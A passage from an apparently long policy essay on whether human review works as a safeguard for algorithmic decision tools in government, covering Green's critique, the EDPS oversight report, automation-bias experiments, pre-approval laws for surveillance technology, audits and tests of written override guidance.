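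A judge can reject a bad draft before it harms anyone, but if an agent has already sent an order to the parties, the judge can only try to correct it. To comply with the 2026 statement, a judge would presumably have to approve the order before the agent sent it. The statement also limits judges to approved tools with web access disabled, which should prevent an agent from acting on outside websites, though not necessarily within the court's own systems.

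The UK's AI playbook accepts testing and later checks for fast services. That may be enough for an agent that sorts incoming mail, since a clerk can move a misfiled letter, but it would not be enough for one that stops benefit payments, because a family could miss the rent before anyone looked at a sample.

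## Can review by officials be the main safeguard?

When people doubt an algorithmic tool, governments often promise that an official will review its output. Green, who surveyed 41 policies on such review, argues that it mostly does not work as promised and that promising it does harm. If so, better instructions for officials would only improve a safeguard that governments already rely on too much.

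### Why Green distrusts review

Green argues that restricting solely automated decisions changes little, because most high-stakes government tools already leave the final decision to a person. An agency can also avoid the restriction by adding someone who approves everything. Policies that stress discretion give officials more power, which they often use badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates.

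Green argues that asking for "meaningful" review doesn't solve this, because the usual ways of making review meaningful can fail or backfire. In some experiments, explanations made people trust a tool more even when it was wrong. Training people and telling them to verify a machine's output also didn't stop them from deferring to it.

One reason to expect such results is that an agency often buys a tool because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a similar job "an impossible task" in 1983. Her point applies less to a hotline worker, who isn't repeating the tool's calculation and has heard things from the caller that aren't in the tool's data.

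Green also argues that if officials can't catch a tool's mistakes, requiring them to review its output makes the tool look safer than it is. Green's main example is *Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin court let judges consider risk scores but not base a sentence on them. There is no reason to show judges a score that may only support a sentence they would have given anyway. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and then its accuracy matters a great deal.

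Review can also shift blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The system's suppliers blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the detective had not chosen to buy it.

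The Detroit case is good evidence that leaders can blame staff for a bad tool. It is harder to show that promises of review cause governments to adopt bad tools, since we rarely know what they would have done without those promises. *Loomis* comes closest to showing this, because the court made judges' discretion a condition of using the scores.

The evidence that officials review badly also depends on the comparison. *Man and Machine* describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but their departures from the advice left them less accurate than the algorithm alone. An agency that may lawfully automate a decision should compare staff who use the tool with the tool alone. If the law requires a person to decide, the agency should compare staff who have the tool with staff who don't.

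### Justify the tool, then get approval

Green's alternative is institutional oversight in two stages. Before using a tool for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing. Green would rule out some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the tool was. For other uses, the tool's right role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. A tool is trustworthy in this sense if rigorous, open tests have shown it to be accurate and fair enough for the stakes, whatever its users think of it.

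| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is less trustworthy** | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the tool helps them | Only people |
| **Tool is more trustworthy** | Mainly or only the tool | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the tool helps them |

A well-tested tool that allocates school places by published criteria could therefore run almost by itself. Workers at the hypothetical hotline need a lot of discretion, so the county could not use its tool until it had evidence that they make better decisions with it.

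Green would gather that evidence by starting with quick, cheap laboratory experiments on ordinary people and then testing the officials who would use the tool. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring how officials use the tool after launch, because that can change. In 2022, Green found no policy that required testing officials and tools together before use.

In the second stage, the agency would publish its justification and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. A city council could vote on the proposal. A state or federal agency could publish it, take comments and answer them, as American agencies already do for regulations. If the tool later caused harm, people could ask the leaders who proposed it why they had thought it was safe.

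Holding a tool back until it has been tested can do harm. If seeing the scores did help Colorado's workers prevent injuries, delaying the tool for two years of laboratory tests would have left some children there worse off. A county could shorten the delay by testing the tool while using it, as Colorado did, and showing workers the scores for a random selection of families.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

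In its September 2025 report on human oversight, the EDPS reached much the same view as Green. It lists twelve assumptions that it considers mistaken or too optimistic:

- *About the technology:* a system will only meet the conditions its designers expected; it will hand unusual cases to a person.
- *About people working with it:* automation doesn't influence their judgment; a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it; reviewers have real authority to decide; people and machines do better together; reviewers have the means to override; transparency and explanations improve oversight; oversight can make up for a system's defects.
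- *About the reviewers themselves:* they know what to do; they are able to do it; their intentions fit the role.

The assumption most relevant to the lack of override criteria is that reviewers know what to do. According to the EDPS, many organizations introduce systems without clear protocols on when a person should step in. Judges and police in Spain's Basque Country, for example, reportedly weren't sure how to use scores that predict severe violence by a partner. Polish job counselors also lacked clear guidelines on when and how to override their profiling tool.

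A machine's suggestion can strongly influence even an expert. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers, and even among very experienced readers it fell from 82% to 46%. Wrong suggestions may be much rarer in a working clinic, so readers there could be misled less often, but they could also trust the suggestions more.

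Many of the EDPS's other examples are failures such as plane crashes and a fatal accident with a self-driving car. They show that each assumption can be wrong, but not how often it is wrong in a benefits office.

To improve oversight, the EDPS recommends decent working conditions, enough time, suitable expertise, clear screens, and training that includes examples of the system failing. It also recommends giving reviewers criteria for judging whether a decision is good when there is no objectively right answer. Here the EDPS comes close to asking for an override criterion, but it doesn't write one. Its 2026 checklist later turned many of these recommendations into questions for managers.

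The report also recommends designing oversight that assumes reviewers will sometimes be wrong or biased. It takes this idea, *institutionalized distrust*, from a 2023 article by Laux. An organization would rotate the people who supervise a system, involve several of them in decisions, let people challenge the results in court, and publish tests of how well its oversight works. Airport security already does some of this testing by projecting fictional threats onto X-ray images and telling screeners immediately whether they missed one.

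Even with all this, the EDPS doesn't think reviewers can make up for a bad system. It wants public evaluation and approval before use, and a ban on systems that violate the law or fundamental rights.

### What reviewers can still do

Neither Green nor the EDPS shows that review is useless. Green acknowledges that Allegheny's staff overrode many wrong scores, and Colorado's workers seem to have performed at least as well as their tool.

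Better conditions might also help more officials catch mistakes. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the causes of automation bias include motivation, organization and context, which the agency controls. But the Act's duty to make reviewers aware of the bias falls on the system's supplier, who can add an on-screen warning but can't reduce officials' caseloads.

The effects of better design are harder to predict. In the experiment reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, showing people the reasoning behind automated advice helped them use it more accurately and reach correct decisions faster. Telling them how confident the system was in each case had no overall benefit. These results conflict with the advice of the EDPS, which recommends confidence scores and is wary of explanations. The researchers were mainly interested in fields such as defense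 and aviation, so an agency would still have to test both features on its own staff.

Reasons unrelated to accuracy may also require a person to make the decision. Canada's directive reserves the final decision for a person at its two highest impact levels, and English courts expect an official who has discretion to exercise it. These reasons are a strong reply to anyone who wants to automate such decisions because officials make mistakes, but a weaker reply to Green, who would often keep the official and remove the tool.

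Approval before use can also miss faults, and it cannot account for later changes in a case. A council that had examined Allegheny's tool in early 2016 might not have found a fault that affected live scores later that year. Nor could it have known that one mother's violent partner would move out. Only someone handling the case can use new information like that. Approval is better suited to questions about the tool as a whole, such as whether it is lawful and whether it works.

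### Doing without the tool, or without the official

An agency that doesn't use a tool avoids the tool's errors but keeps its officials' own. Whether that is better depends on the tool, and the evidence is often poor. *Man and Machine* cites a review of 22 observational studies of risk assessment in criminal justice, which found that the tools were associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the reviewers rated the evidence as weak.

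Full automation would prevent harmful overrides, which the bail research suggests are common, but people would then depend on appeals. Green objects that the right to a later review helps only people who know about it and can pursue it, usually after the harm has begun. If a tool wrongly refuses benefits to 100 people, 30 of them appeal, and reviewers correct 80% of those mistakes, 24 people get their benefits and 76 don't. Strong appeal rights could improve these numbers, for example by letting people appeal with one phone call and continuing existing payments until the case is reviewed. Michigan's fraud system shows the danger of automation when these rights are weak, but it provides little evidence of how well strong rights would work.

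Automation can also remove useful work that nobody had noticed officials doing. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) ran a field experiment in Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where some analysts got their case lists from managers and others from an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases completed on time by five percentage points. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, and the algorithm did not. The experiment tested how cases were assigned, not how they were decided, but an agency that tested only an algorithm's predictions could easily miss a similar problem.

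### Testing, audit and public registers

The trials in Peru and Colorado show that working agencies can test officials and tools together, but the results may not hold once a tool is used more widely or for longer. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who responds more to recommendations when more cases come with one. If that is realistic, a trial that shows scores in half of all cases could underestimate their influence once every case has one. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) addresses the possibility that a tool's effect changes as officials gain experience with it.

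A trial should also show why a tool helped. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, recommends assigning students to advisors at random and recording how the advisors used each output. Otherwise, an agency might credit the software with results that came from a few good advisors, and then find that the software doesn't help elsewhere.

Independent audits can detect problems that appear after launch. The EDPS wants outside auditors to examine how much reviewers depend on a system, whether they have enough time, and whether their managers welcome disagreement. If there are too many decisions to review, auditors can take a sample, with more cases from high-risk groups. But auditors will often find a mistake only after it has hurt someone, and people outside the sample get no protection unless the agency fixes the cause.

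Auditors also need access and power. When the English exams regulator used an algorithm to standardize grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm, but the regulator asked for non-disclosure agreements. An external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

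Public registers require less of an agency. They let outsiders find out that a tool exists and ask about it, but entries can omit how officials review its output, as many in Canada's register do. An agency can also register a bad tool and keep using it.

### Cities that vote before police buy

Some American cities already require approval before surveillance technology is used, though not for benefit or child-protection tools. The legal website Lawfare counted 14 localities with such laws. In all but one, the city council or a separate body could reject a purchase. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where, according to the news site The Appeal, the council must approve a technology before anyone may fund, acquire or use it.

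San Diego's 2022 law is unusually thorough. Wray (2022), in *San Diego’s surveillance tech ordinance receives approval*, explains that city staff must hold community meetings and submit an impact report and a use policy. A privacy board then reviews the surveillance technology, the council votes, and the city reviews each approved technology every year. Oakland's law sets a more explicit test. According to the campaign group EFF, lawmakers may approve a technology only if its benefits outweigh its costs, it protects civil rights, and no less costly alternative would work.

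These laws have had some effect. Restore the Fourth's *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances* reports that police in Somerville, Massachusetts, withdrew requests for license plate readers and video analysis software after councilors objected. But the same group, which campaigns for such laws, says that San Francisco police avoided their city's law by working with private businesses. A council can also narrow its own law, as San Diego did in 2024 when it exempted tools such as databases and security cameras from public review, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026). A similar exemption in a law on risk scores could leave out many of the systems that supply data for the scores.

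The city laws partly test Green's proposal. They show that elected bodies can review technology before police use it, and sometimes stop it. Green would also require evidence that officers can recognize the technology's mistakes, which is a separate question from its cost or effect on privacy. Canada's directive requires ministers on a cabinet committee, rather than the public, to approve its highest-risk tools.

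| Safeguard | What it is best at preventing | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not using the tool | The tool's own errors | Loses any benefit and leaves officials' errors | Colorado's trial favored using its tool; evidence from criminal justice is weak |
| Full automation with appeals | Harmful overrides | Many people won't appeal | Bail research favors the tool; Michigan's system went badly wrong |
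| Testing officials with the tool | Tools that make decisions worse | Behavior may change later | Randomized trials in Colorado and Peru |
| Independent audit | Faults that appear after launch | Often comes after the harm | Mostly single cases |
| Public register | Secret use | Doesn't stop a bad tool | Canada's register exposed gaps in disclosure |
| Approval before use | Tools that shouldn't be used at all | Exemptions and evasion | City laws on surveillance, with mixed results |

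### Does written guidance change what officials do?

The case for an override criterion assumes that officials would act on it, and the most direct test of written instructions in this area gives little reason to expect that they would. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the warnings that the Wisconsin court ordered in *Loomis*. They asked 878 Americans with jury experience, none of them judges, to decide on bail in 50 real cases whose outcomes the researchers knew.

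The warnings changed people's estimates of risk and their confidence, but didn't change their decisions or make them better at identifying defendants who went on to reoffend. Plainer language made no difference, and neither did telling people that the machine's predictions weren't very accurate. With strong graphical warnings, feedback and payment for correct answers, participants followed the advice less, but they became less likely to follow it when it was closer to the truth. *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* shows that a warning can make people more suspicious of a tool without helping them tell good advice from bad.

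A larger European experiment, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, supports the same conclusion. In it, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality. Others had advice from one that used both and strongly favored men, and the researchers warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. This second group followed the biased AI as often as the first group followed the fairer one. Everyone who used the biased AI received the warning, so the experiment can't show whether they would have followed it more often without it.

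In follow-up interviews and workshops for *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab, participants asked for better guidance on when to override algorithmic tools. They also said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. The paper therefore calls for clearer guidelines, but it didn't test any. Clearer guidelines may not achieve much if managers reward speed or profit.

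Official recommendations have often had disappointing effects in American courts too. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's attempt to use risk tools to reduce incarceration of low-risk offenders had little or no effect, much like Kentucky's reform. Kentucky's judges could depart from the recommendation for almost any stated reason, so that reform did not test a real override criterion.

More specific instructions worked better in the sales-forecasting experiment and in the structured changes to Static-99 scores. In Peru, Ferreira and Cermeño León found that suggesting a completion date for a case raised timely completion by about four percentage points. This shows that a short written prompt can change what officials do, although the result did not concern overriding.

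Training may help as well. The EDPS cites research in which people who had experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards. In Green's sources, training also reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

None of these studies compared the decisions of officials given a written override criterion with those of officials given only permission to override. The invented county could do this with its specimen instruction. It would have to assign whole teams, because workers can't forget the instruction between calls and may share it with colleagues. Both groups would then decide the same made-up cases, and overriding the tool would be correct in half of them. If workers without the instruction got 50% right, the county would need about 170 decisions in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 65%. It would need more in practice, because members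 of a team tend to make similar mistakes.
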